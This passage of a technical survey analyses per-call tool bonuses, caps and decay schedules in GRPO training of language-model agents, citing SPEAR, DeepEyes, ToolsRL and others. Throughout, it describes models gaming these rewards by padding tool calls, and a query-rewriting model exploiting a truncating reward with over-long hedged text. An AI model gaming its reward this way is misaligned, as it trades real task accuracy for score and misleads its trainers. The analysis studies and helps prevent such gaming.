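GRPO gives the same result in its extreme cases. If every attempt in a group is wrong, only an unconditional bonus reinforces the attempts that called a tool, and if every attempt is right, the conditional and unconditional bonuses are identical. Zheng and colleagues argue that making the bonus conditional on a correct answer discourages unnecessary actions. It does so in failed attempts, but a useless call in a successful attempt receives the same bonus either way.

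Giving the bonus only for correct answers also weakens it when the model most needs practice. Before training, Su and colleagues found that the model was correct 23.2% of the time when it used operations and 49.5% when it didn't. At those accuracies, an unconditional bonus would have to exceed 0.26 to make operations worthwhile, while a conditional bonus would have to exceed 1.13, more than the reward for the right answer itself. This assumes that the model used operations on questions of average difficulty, which may not be true. Su and colleagues chose the unconditional bonus to reward the attempt itself while the model was still failing.

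Zheng and colleagues instead addressed the problem by choosing the training questions carefully. They removed questions that the untrained model always or never answered correctly. Among the questions about fine detail, they kept only those it could solve when shown the right region. This suits a conditional bonus, because the model would never have earned the bonus on questions it always gets wrong and would have earned it for useless zooms on questions it always gets right. As the model improves, though, more of the remaining questions become easy.

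They also compared the two forms directly, with these accuracies in percent:

| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Text reasoning only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Zoom tool, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Zoom tool, unconditional bonus | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Zoom tool, conditional bonus | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With the unconditional bonus, it kept zooming at a low, constant rate, and with the conditional bonus, it zoomed more as training went on. The conditional bonus had the highest accuracy, but it beat the unconditional one by only 0.8 to 3.0 points. On V\*, the difference was five questions, and Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs.

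The run without a bonus is a poor baseline. Its 53.4% on HR-Bench 4K is 15 points below the untrained model and 22 below the model trained to reason only in text. A model that stops zooming should score about as well as one trained to reason only in text, so something else probably went wrong in that run. Compared with text-only training, training with the conditional bonus scored 1.6 points higher on V\*, 0.3 lower on HR-Bench 4K and 11.8 higher on HR-Bench 8K, so the evidence for zooming comes mainly from the largest images.

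AdaReasoner's main text describes a third option, which reverses the condition. A right answer earns the full reward with or without tools, and a wrong answer earns partial credit for the quality of its calls. This rule would stop rewarding useless calls in successful attempts. But the published formula adds the tool score to right and wrong answers alike, so a right answer with no calls would score less than a right answer with one good call.

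### One trajectory under every design

Suppose a model has to read the route number of a distant bus in a large photograph. It makes four calls to a cropping tool:

1. It crops the bus, but the number is still too small to read.
2. It asks for an area outside the photograph and gets an error.
3. It repeats the first crop exactly.
4. It crops the sign above the windscreen, where the number is legible.

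It then answers, reading the number correctly in one version and misreading a digit in the other. The trajectory has four turns and four calls, three of them valid.

To make the designs comparable, the table gives every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, and leaves out format rewards. Depending on the design, the bonus is 0.1 for each turn, for each valid call, or for any use of a tool. The 0.1 is an assumed figure for the DeepEyes bonus. Pixel Reasoner's reward keeps its original settings and counts failed operations. For AdaReasoner's average, a perfect mean score of 4 adds 0.1. The failed call has a valid image but an invalid area, so it scores 3.5, and the mean of the four calls is 3.875. The table also shows the reward for a right answer after a single good crop, and what a fifth call would add if it were another copy of the first.

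| Design | Four calls, right | Four calls, wrong | One call, right | Another repeat adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Turns | 1.400 | 0.400 | 1.100 | +0.1 |
| Turns, if right | 1.400 | 0.000 | 1.100 | +0.1 if right |
| Valid calls | 1.300 | 0.300 | 1.100 | +0.1 |
| Valid calls, if right | 1.300 | 0.000 | 1.100 | +0.1 if right |
| Any tool use | 1.100 | 0.100 | 1.100 | 0 |
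| Any tool use, if right (DeepEyes) | 1.100 | 0.000 | 1.100 | 0 |
| Target rate, no other attempt in eight used a tool (Pixel Reasoner) | 0.938 | −0.063 | 1.088 | −0.05 |
| Target rate, already reached | 0.850 | −0.150 | 1.000 | −0.05 |
| Average call quality (AdaReasoner's formula) | 1.097 | 0.097 | 1.100 | +0.0006 |
| Average call quality, if wrong (AdaReasoner's description) | 1.000 | 0.097 | 1.000 | +0.0006 if wrong |

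A bonus that counts turns or valid calls scores the four-call answer higher than the one-call answer, even if the bonus is conditional. A single bonus for any tool use scores them equally, so it neither encourages nor discourages the extra calls.

Under AdaReasoner's formula, the one-call answer leads by only 0.003. In a group where every answer is right, GRPO's normalisation magnifies even a gap this small, which here favours the shorter attempt. But the gap comes entirely from the failed call. Without that call, the repeated crop would have a perfect score like the others and the two trajectories would tie.

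Only Pixel Reasoner penalizes the repeat. It penalizes the fourth crop, which found the number, by the same amount, so an extra crop is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. Tasks that need several steps require a higher $N$, which lets the model make useless calls up to that number without penalty.

None of these designs can distinguish between individual calls, which would require information about what each call was for. The reward in *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) credits only the first call aimed at each piece of evidence a question requires and penalises later calls aimed at the same piece. But it needs a list of that evidence for every training question and a judge model to match the calls to it.

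If a trainer can't afford such a judge, the choice of bonus depends on what the model is doing wrong. If it sends broken calls, it needs a bonus that rewards valid ones, and averaging call quality does this while giving the model much less incentive to add calls. A model that makes working calls but rarely tries the tool needs only a single bonus for using it. A per-turn bonus suits neither case because it rewards both broken and extra calls.

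## Setting the size of the bonus and its cap

A trainer who has settled what to count still has to choose the reward per call and the cap. SPEAR's reward is a convenient example because the formula is short and its developers explained the cap. With $v$ for the number of turns that contain a valid call,

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \min(1,\; 0.1\,v) + R_{\text{format}}$$

where the outcome reward is +1 or −1 and the format reward is 0.1 or 0. According to *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, the cap keeps the tool reward smaller than the outcome reward, so that the model doesn't earn its score by repeating meaningless calls. SPEAR also multiplies the tool reward by a weight that shrinks during training. The calculations below take that weight at its starting value of 1. They come from arithmetic on the formula, not from the SPEAR paper.

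### What the cap guarantees

Without the format reward, a wrong answer scores between −1 and 0 and a right one between 1 and 2, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one, however many calls the agent makes. The format reward narrows the gap slightly, because a well-formatted wrong answer with ten calls scores 0.1.

A cap of 1 is stricter than this ordering needs. The rewards for success and failure differ by 2, so any cap below 1.9 would preserve the ordering, and an agent limited to 18 calls would need no cap. The gap between the two rewards determines how large the cap can be, and it varies between codebases. If a trainer copies SPEAR's bonus and cap into code that scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, a failure with ten calls earns the same reward as a success with none.

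The ordering also doesn't stop training from reinforcing failures that score above their group's mean. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds without a call, another fails after ten calls, and the other six fail without any calls. The rewards are 1, 0 and six times −1, with a mean of −0.625, so the failure with ten calls gets an advantage of +0.90. If those calls were honest attempts to get some code working, they are what the trainer wanted to encourage, but ten copies of a program that prints a constant would get the same +0.90.

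### What one more call is worth

The cap ranks single attempts, but training shapes habits, and a habit succeeds or fails on average. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $v$ calls, up to ten, its expected reward is

$$2p - 1 + 0.1\,v$$

One more call adds 0.1 to the reward, so it raises the agent's expected reward if it lowers the chance of success by less than 5 percentage points, the threshold given earlier.

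Small losses in accuracy can add up, even if the bonus is never large enough for a failure to score higher than a success. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly without its tool, and each useless call lowers its accuracy by 4 percentage points, perhaps because the output distracts it or fills up its context. Each call still raises the expected total reward, because it adds a bonus of 0.1 and reduces the outcome reward by only 0.08. After ten calls, accuracy has fallen to 50% and the outcome reward has fallen by 0.8, but the bonus has added 1.0, so the total has risen from 0.8 to 1.0.

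Because the cap limits bonuses to $C$, an agent never gains by giving up more than $C$ in expected outcome reward. If the rewards for success and failure differ by $D$, the policy with the highest total reward is at most $C/D$ less accurate than the most accurate policy possible. For SPEAR that limit is 50 percentage points, which is too loose to protect accuracy on hard tasks. An agent that makes ten calls and always fails averages a reward of 0, while one that never calls a tool and is right 40% of the time averages −0.2.

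A conditional bonus is safer here. If only right answers earn the tool reward, the expected reward becomes

$$p\,(2 + 0.1\,v) - 1$$

The first call is then worth making if it lowers the success rate by less than about 4.8% of its current value (1 − 2/2.1), which is 1.4 percentage points at a success rate of 30%. This tolerance shrinks with each further call, because a wrong answer also loses the bonus for the earlier calls, and by the tenth call it is 3.3%. The table gives the drop in success rate, in percentage points, that the bonus exactly offsets.

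| Success rate without calls | Unconditional, first call | Unconditional, ten calls | Conditional, first call | Conditional, ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0 | 50 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 50 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 30% | 5.0 | more than all 30 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 10% | 5.0 | more than all 10 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

With the conditional bonus, the ten calls are no longer worth making if each lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, since the expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5. They are still worth making if each lowers accuracy by 2 points, because the expected reward rises from 0.8 to 1.1 even though accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

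These are the worst cases the reward permits. A model may never learn such a habit, or its calls may raise accuracy enough to be worth making without any bonus.

### When GRPO cancels the weight

The break-even figures assume that training responds to rewards in proportion to their size. This assumption fails in GRPO when the attempts in a group all succeed or all fail, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight of the bonus. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, four with one call and four with three, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether a call earns 0.1 or 0.01.

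Gwak and Ritter divide by the sample standard deviation, which would make the two values −0.94 and +0.94. Their code adds a constant of one millionth to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In the example, that constant would halve the advantages only once the bonus per call had shrunk to about a millionth.

In a group with both right and wrong answers, most of the standard deviation comes from the outcome reward, so the weight matters again. The next table gives the difference in advantage between a right attempt with three calls and a right attempt with one. In the group with seven right answers, four of the right attempts made three calls, and the other three and the wrong attempt made one call each. In the evenly split group, half of the right attempts and half of the wrong ones made three calls.

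| Group of eight | Divided, 0.1 per call | Divided, 0.01 per call | Not divided, 0.1 per call | Not divided, 0.01 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right, or all wrong | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Seven right | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Four right | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

In the evenly split group, a right answer beats a wrong one by about 2, so two extra calls in a unanimous group count as much as being right rather than wrong does in the split one. Unanimous groups also become more common as the model improves, so the push towards more calls grows as it becomes unnecessary. If attempts succeed independently 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight are entirely correct, and at 95%, 66% are.

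In a unanimous group, the number of calls that earn a bonus still matters. Any attempt with fewer than ten calls can raise its reward relative to the others by making one more, and the pressure to add calls ends only when every attempt has made the same number or reached the cap. Under normalised GRPO, the cap therefore acts more like a target. A trainer who wants three calls should set the cap at three, because lowering the bonus per call won't achieve that.

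*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly a different kind of small reward can work out. Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with an outcome reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the model also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction. The added reward was 0.1 times the change in that score from one step to the next. These added rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success.

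With the prediction reward, the four-billion-parameter model's success rate fell to zero by training step 85, compared with about 49.5% without it. Its predictions had become perfect, but every attempt ran to the 50-step limit without completing the task. Wang repeated the run at weights of 0.01 and 0.03, and success again ended at 1% or lower. In groups where every attempt had failed, advantages reached between ±7 and ±9 at all three weights. These exceed the ±1 in the example because this training code calculates the standard deviation over the individual steps of all the attempts, up to 200 values, so a few unusual steps can be many standard deviations from the mean.

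When Wang removed only the division, success rose from 0% to 51.6%. Removing the prediction reward as well gave 52.6%, so without the division the reward neither helped nor hurt. Wang also tried random rewards with the same variance, which the model could not control, and success fell to 23.4%. Amplified noise was therefore harmful in itself, but success fell to 0% only when the model could raise the reward without doing the task.

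A step bonus fits that description, since any model can make another call. But the cap eventually removes the variation, and this experiment did not reward calls. Wang is the sole author, most of the runs used one seed, and the success rates come from small validation sets, though a fall from about 50% to zero is far outside their noise. Gwak and Ritter suggest a useful check, in which the trainer calculates the extra rewards as usual and then shuffles them among the attempts that gave the majority answer. This keeps the group's spread of rewards but removes their link to behaviour. Applied to a step bonus, the check would show whether any gain came from the calls or only from the extra variation.

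### Leaving out the division

The simplest fix is to skip the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. In the group with eight right answers, the advantages shrink from ±1 to ±0.1, and the break-even figures then correctly describe the incentive.

Other papers also support leaving out the division when rewards lie close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training collapse in agents, proves a lower bound on the error of GRPO's update that rises as reward variance falls. With everything else equal, the bound is a hundred times higher for the group of eight right answers, whose variance is 0.01, than for an evenly split group, whose variance is about 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts per task, the division keeps only which one scored higher. Two right answers with four and five calls would then get the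 same pair of advantages as a right and a wrong answer.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact. A step bonus falls between these cases, because the count of calls is exact but is a very noisy measure of useful work.

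The division is meant to strengthen the learning signal from rare successes. With outcome rewards of +1 and −1, a lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65 with the division and +1.75 without it, while a success in an evenly split group gets +1 either way. Removing the division did not hurt performance in Wang's runs, although it could be expected to on long tasks, where successes are rare. In a larger evaluation on 140 games, a single run without the division or the prediction reward succeeded on 57.9%, against an average of 44.1% for three runs with ordinary GRPO.

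Two partial remedies keep the division, and both did worse in Wang's experiment. Dropping every group in which all attempts failed prevented the collapse, but success ended at 39.6%, about 10 points below ordinary training. This filter discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step. Normalising the prediction reward separately, as GDPO does, and limiting its contribution to the original weight also prevented a collapse, but success ended at 31.2% in one run and 42.2% in another. Separate normalisation still magnifies small differences up to a fixed limit, whether or not they matter.

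SPEAR skips the division too, partly because its developers didn't want to favour groups with little variation. Its filter, which drops a quarter of the groups, also helps. A unanimous group varies only in its bonus, so it usually has a smaller spread than a mixed group and is removed first. Once unanimous groups make up more than a quarter of the total, some get through. With groups of eight, those with all answers right reach that share on their own at a success rate of about 84%. The remaining unanimous groups still push towards more calls, but only weakly without the division.

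### Why a payment per step can change the best behaviour

There is a precise account of which added rewards are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, started from a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

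where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An added reward of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

The reason is easiest to see with $\gamma = 1$. Each state along the way contributes its potential once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum F = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

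*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general version, in which the end term is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ after $T$ steps. Every attempt at a task has the same start, so if the potential of the final state is always zero, the added reward has the same total for every attempt and can't favour one way of behaving over another. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement of this result. Single moves around a loop can earn a positive reward, but the agent can't raise its total by going round again.

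Conversely, potential-based rewards are the only rewards on transitions that are guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every environment, apart from rescaling the original reward. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that were not potential-based.

Their theorem can be applied to step bonuses, although they don't do so themselves. A language-model agent's state includes the whole transcript, and therefore the number of calls it has made. Let the potential be 0.1 times that number. Each call then adds a reward of 0.1, exactly as a step bonus does. But the final state must have a potential of zero, so an agent that answers after four calls must lose 0.4 when it answers. A step bonus is a potential-based reward without this final deduction. The agent keeps 0.1 per call, and the total depends on how long it chose to continue, so the bonus can change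 which behaviour is best, as it did in the example of ten calls at 4 points each. The cap limits the total bonus but doesn't deduct any of it at the end.

The effect of a constant bonus per step depends on whether the task can end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states the theorem for tasks that never end or that finish in an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. In a task that never ends, the bonus is harmless because the agent collects the same discounted sum however it behaves. But an agent that decides when to answer can collect more by waiting.

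Under GRPO, adding the repayment would cancel the bonus, because GRPO scores whole attempts and every attempt's bonus would add up to zero. Potential-based rewards can speed up learning only in methods that credit single steps, such as PPO, which uses a second model to do this. For a bonus to have any effect under GRPO, its total must differ between attempts, and then the theorem no longer guarantees that the best behaviour stays the same.

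Wang's prediction reward looked potential-based because it was a difference between successive scores, but it still ruined the agent's performance. It did not subtract the accumulated reward at the end of the episode. Its potential also depended on the model's predictions, not on the state alone, so the theorem did not cover it. Moreover, the theorem concerns total reward, whereas the damage came from dividing individual step rewards by their standard deviation.

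A trainer also cannot reliably convert an unsafe bonus into a safe one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a 2015 method for rewriting any added reward in potential form, and later work showing that the rewriting can itself change the best behaviour. The researchers who showed this proposed shrinking the added reward until it has no influence by the end of training.

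### Calls beyond the cap are free

A cap stops rewarding extra calls but doesn't penalize them. SPEAR's formula caps the bonus at ten calls, so a right answer earns the same reward after 25 calls as after ten. On search questions, SPEAR's models still made about 14 calls per question, four more than the formula rewards. Those searches may well have been useful, and the developers credit the bonus with preventing hasty conclusions.

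Once the bonus reaches its cap, only the effect on accuracy discourages another call. SPEAR weakens this deterrent by masking attempts that exceed the length limit, so the longest padded attempts don't receive a negative update.

A limit on output length can hide problems when the reward includes no penalty for length, as a case from TikTok's video search shows. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that rewrites a user's query using the last video the user watched. The model could write at most 30 tokens. The relevance model that ranks videos on the live service provided the reward by scoring how well the rewritten query matched videos that users had clicked on and videos they had ignored.

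During a pilot, the rewritten queries grew longer each week and the length limit cut off more of them, but the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues found two causes. The model had learned to hedge by naming several things the user might have meant, and the relevance model slightly favoured queries with more matching words. The reward also didn't penalise overruns, because the relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens, so a query that would have run on for another 30 earned as much as one that stopped in time.

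They added a penalty that multiplies the reward by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05} \times 0.98^{\,c}$$

where $L$ is the length in tokens and $c$ is 1 if the limit cut the query off and 0 otherwise. A query that hits the limit loses only about 3% of its reward. Wen and colleagues then trained the model twice on the same week of data, with and without the penalty, and tested both versions on the following week.

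| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off by the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The shorter queries also scored higher on the reward's own measure, so the padding, which had not been penalized before, had not helped. A 3% penalty was probably enough because training compared the two best and two worst of 30 candidate queries for each search, so a small penalty could decide which of several similar candidates counted as best.

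CoRe is not a tool-using agent, its developers used preference training instead of GRPO, and its limit applied to the text, not to a bonus. An agent that makes 25 calls also does real work with them, whereas CoRe's text past the limit was lost. But in both cases the reward is flat beyond a certain point, so training does not push the model back once it has drifted past that point.

### Choosing the numbers

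To set the cap, a trainer can multiply the largest acceptable loss of accuracy by the difference between the outcome rewards. With SPEAR's rewards, a maximum loss of 5 points gives a cap of 0.1, or 0.01 for each of ten calls. If the code divides by the standard deviation, this calculation fails in groups where every attempt has the same outcome, so the trainer should remove the division first. The number of calls that earn a bonus should be close to the number the task needs, which the trainer can estimate from the shortest successful attempts in the logs.

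A bonus this small may not get a struggling model to practise using its tools. Pixel Reasoner's early accuracy was 26 points lower with its tools than without them, and on SPEAR's scale, offsetting that gap takes a bonus of 0.53, or six rewarded calls. If a bonus of that size stays in place, it also rewards a trained model for giving up as much as 26 points of accuracy to make those calls. No fixed bonus both gets a struggling model to practise and protects the accuracy of a competent one.

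## Withdrawing the bonus as training proceeds

Trainers can avoid this conflict by giving the full bonus while the model is learning to use the tool, then reducing it to zero so that the outcome reward determines which calls are worth making. SPEAR does this and compares the approach with a constant bonus and with no bonus.

### Three runs with a code interpreter

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition maths problems with a Python interpreter. Without a bonus, the model's code kept failing because of basic mistakes such as missing imports, undefined variables, wrong indentation and unprinted results. The number of calls dropped quickly, and the model went back to reasoning in text.

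With a constant bonus, the model learned to call the interpreter, but it kept adding turns. Eventually its attempts filled the context before it gave an answer, and accuracy fell sharply.

A likely cause of this fall is that GRPO reinforces every token of a high-scoring attempt. This makes the model more likely to make another call at every point, even when that call would leave no room for the answer. SPEAR's recipe also masks attempts that exceed the length limit, and if the developers did so here, the attempts that ran out of room did nothing to reduce this tendency. The size of the bonus doesn't explain the fall. An extra call earns 0.1, while an answer with an even chance of being right adds 1.0 to the expected reward, so a model that maximised its reward would always leave room to answer.

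The cap of ten rewarded calls may never have taken effect. The developers list a limit of eight turns for maths runs with a context of about 16,000 tokens (16K) and 15 turns for those with about 30,000 (32K). An agent limited to eight turns earns the bonus for every valid call it can make.

With a decaying bonus, the model kept using the interpreter and avoided both the runaway turns and the fall in accuracy. The developers compare the decaying and constant bonuses only in training curves for a single model. Their test scores compare the decaying bonus with no bonus, so these curves are the only direct evidence that a decaying bonus is better than a constant one.

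### The schedule

SPEAR multiplies the tool reward by a weight $\mu$ that depends on the training step $t$:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\dfrac{\pi t}{T}\right) & t \le T \\ 0 & t > T \end{cases}$$

$T$ is the length of the decay, which the developers set to 200 training steps in all their experiments. The weight falls slowly at first, fastest around step 100 and slowly again at the end. The table shows how this decay changes the incentives calculated earlier for an unconditional bonus with outcome rewards of +1 and −1.

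| Training step | Weight | Reward per valid call | Loss of accuracy that one call offsets | Largest possible bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 5.0 points | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 4.3 points | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 2.5 points | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.7 points | 0.15 |
| 200 onwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maths and search runs last 300 steps, so the model trains for the final 100 without any reward for calling tools. For ALFWorld, the household simulation, the developers list 200 epochs instead of a number of steps. If an epoch is one step there, the bonus reaches zero only as training ends.

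The bonus fades smoothly only because SPEAR leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division, the earlier group of eight right answers, half with one call and half with three, would keep advantages close to −1 and +1 for almost the whole decay. At step 199, when the bonus weight is only 0.00006, the advantages would still be about −0.86 and +0.86, and at step 200 they would drop to zero.

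SPEAR pairs the decay with self-imitation, in which it stores attempts that scored above average and trains the model on them again. The weight on self-imitation rises from 0 to 1 as a mirror image of the decay curve, over 100 to 300 training steps depending on the task. Training therefore shifts from encouraging the model to try its tools to encouraging it to repeat what worked.

The developers recommend decaying the bonus over 100 to 200 training steps, or longer if the tool is hard to master. For a model that already uses its tools well, they suggest a decay period close to zero. They also suggest decaying the bonus over the whole run as a first setting, although they warn that a long decay interferes with the outcome reward. That setting leaves no training steps without the bonus, so the trainer never sees whether tool use would continue without it.

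A fixed schedule also doesn't adjust to how quickly the model learns. *SAAS* (2026), a method for reducing needless searches, trains the agent on outcome reward alone until validation performance stops improving, then adds a reward that discourages unnecessary searches. Adding that reward too early might lead the agent to avoid searches it needs. A trainer could similarly start withdrawing a step bonus once attempts with the tool become as accurate as attempts without it, since the model no longer needs the bonus to offset lower accuracy.

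### What the bonus added

SPEAR's developers trained each model with self-imitation alone and with self-imitation plus the decaying bonus, so comparing the two isolates the bonus's effect. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school maths competition. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and with the bonus.

| Model and context | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
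|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 16K | 63.8 → 66.3 | 56.9 → 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 32K | 66.0 → 71.0 | 60.5 → 61.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, 16K | 81.2 → 81.8 | 75.8 → 78.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, 32K | 81.8 → 85.6 | 78.2 → 80.5 |

The bonus helped in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. Each edition of AIME has only 30 problems, so the average gain is less than one problem and the largest is one and a half. Each score is an average over 30 attempts, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. The developers report one result per configuration, and the eight comparisons come from only four pairs of trained models, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

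The other tests used smaller models on ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy a product that matches a description. Some runs used GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also estimates advantages for individual steps. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.3 → 88.9 | 74.2 → 77.5 |
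| 1.5 billion parameters, GiGPO | 90.6 → 91.2 | 79.0 → 79.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 90.6 → 85.2 (doubtful) | 83.4 → 84.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 93.6 → 94.1 | 87.5 → 83.8 |

The bonus raised the smallest model's success rate on ALFWorld by 11.6 points under GRPO but by only 0.6 under GiGPO. GiGPO already gives the model some feedback on individual steps, which may leave less for the bonus to add.

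In these two environments, every move is a tool call, so the agent can't stop using tools and answer in text. The bonus must therefore help in some other way, perhaps by rewarding actions that the simulator accepts. An agent that makes ten valid moves gets the full bonus whether or not it finishes the chore.

The developers call the two drops at seven billion parameters outliers and suggest that the task and the training algorithm may explain them. The drop on ALFWorld is probably not real, because the result without the bonus exactly matches the smaller model's GiGPO result, both overall and on all six kinds of chore, which suggests a copying error. The WebShop drop has no such problem. Self-imitation alone raised the model's WebShop score from 75.2% to 87.5%, and adding the bonus lowered it by 3.7 points, nearly a third of the gain.

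### Whether the habit outlasts the bonus

SPEAR's search agents still made about 14.4 searches per question after 100 training steps without a bonus. The developers expected this and attribute it to the encouragement early in training. By comparison, the smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained without a bonus made 1.4 searches on questions needing one fact and 3.2 on questions needing several.

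The developers compared their agents with Search-R1 on seven sets of questions. The average scores are 40.7 against 38.5 for the seven-billion-parameter model and 49.3 against 49.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The last figure looks like a misprint, because the seven Search-R1 scores behind it average 47.1. Splitting the sets by type shows where the extra searching may have helped:

| Model | One fact needed (three sets) | Several facts needed (four sets) |
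|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7 billion | 46.7 | 32.1 |
| SPEAR, 7 billion | 44.3 | 38.1 |
| Search-R1, 14 billion | 54.9 | 41.3 |
| SPEAR, 14 billion | 54.9 | 45.2 |

SPEAR gained 6.0 and 3.9 points on questions that need several facts. On questions that need one fact, the smaller model lost 2.4 points and the larger one gained nothing. These results would make sense if searching at length helped on some questions and was only a habit left over from the bonus on others. However, SPEAR also differs from Search-R1 in its self-imitation and its search index, which the developers say slightly lowers its scores. They report no search run without the bonus, so the bonus may not have caused the gains or the long searches.

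Maths agents trained with the same schedule made far fewer calls. With the longer context, Qwen2.5-32B finished at 7.1 tool turns per problem and Qwen3-32B at 4.4. The developers credit the cap and the decay, but both averages are well below the cap of ten, and the context space each call uses may matter more. Qwen3 wrote more than 12,000 tokens per maths problem, so further calls left less room for its reasoning, whereas the search agents could take up to 32 turns on much shorter questions.

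### Separate stages

A trainer can split training into two stages and drop the tool reward between them, instead of fading it out. In the first stage of *R1-Searcher*, an early example, the model earns reward only for retrieving documents and for correct format. The second stage replaces the retrieval reward with one for the answer, scored by how many words it shares with the reference answer. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) also teaches search first, then rewards only exactly correct answers. Its developers expect the second stage to make searching less exhaustive and more accurate.

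The most detailed results come from ToolsRL, the method in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom, rotate, flip, and draw lines and points on images. In the first stage, a program compares each tool result with a known correct one, such as the right way up for a rotated document. The reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{best}} + R_{\text{named}}\right) + R_{\text{format}}$$

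where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the score of the best tool result in the attempt and $R_{\text{named}}$ is the score of the result that the model names in its answer. An extra call can raise the best score but never lower it. With that term alone, the model made many redundant calls, and with only the other term it made few calls and explored little. In the second stage, the model earns reward only for answers and format. Each stage lasts 200 steps.

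The developers also trained models with both kinds of reward at once, with answer reward alone, and with the DeepEyes bonus for right answers that used a tool. These are the scores on four of their eleven tests:

| Training | Rotated documents | Shrunken infographics | Visual search | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 70.6 |
| Answer reward and DeepEyes bonus | 71.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 68.3 |
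| Tool and answer rewards together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 70.5 |
| Tool rewards, then answer reward | 77.3 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 70.2 |

The order made a large difference. When the developers combined the same rewards in a single stage, the model often reverted to reasoning in text and scored lower than it did with answer-only training on all four of these tests, though by only 0.1 points on tables. With two stages, it scored much higher on rotated documents and shrunken infographics, where manipulating the image matters most. On the seven tests not in the table, its lead over answer-only training never exceeded three points.

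Part of the two-stage model's advantage may come from longer training, since it trained for 400 steps and the others may have trained for 200. The scores also vary between runs. The two-stage design scores 77.3 on rotated documents in this comparison and 79.4 in another, where the design appears to be the same. That 2.1-point difference is too small to explain the two-stage model's lead on rotated documents, but it is as large as many of the gaps on the other tests.

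In the second stage, the model made three to five unrewarded tool calls per question. The developers cite this as evidence of a lasting habit, not reward hacking, but some of those calls appear to have been unnecessary on document questions. The model used several kinds of tool in 98.9% of document cases, and nearly all its calls were zooms, rotations or flips. The developers had left about 30% of the documents the right way up. If the 98.9% covers every document, the model was rotating or flipping many that needed no correction.

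More calls also didn't consistently go with higher accuracy. The final model made 6.98 calls and scored 67.1 when the first stage mixed upright documents with rotated ones, but made 4.26 calls and scored 79.4 when that stage used only rotated or flipped ones. With upright documents included, the model had learned to report the original image as the correct one without checking. In another test, changing the zoom reward raised the number of calls from 2.13 to 3.20 and accuracy from 42.9% to 46.3%.

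### Telling a useful habit from a leftover one

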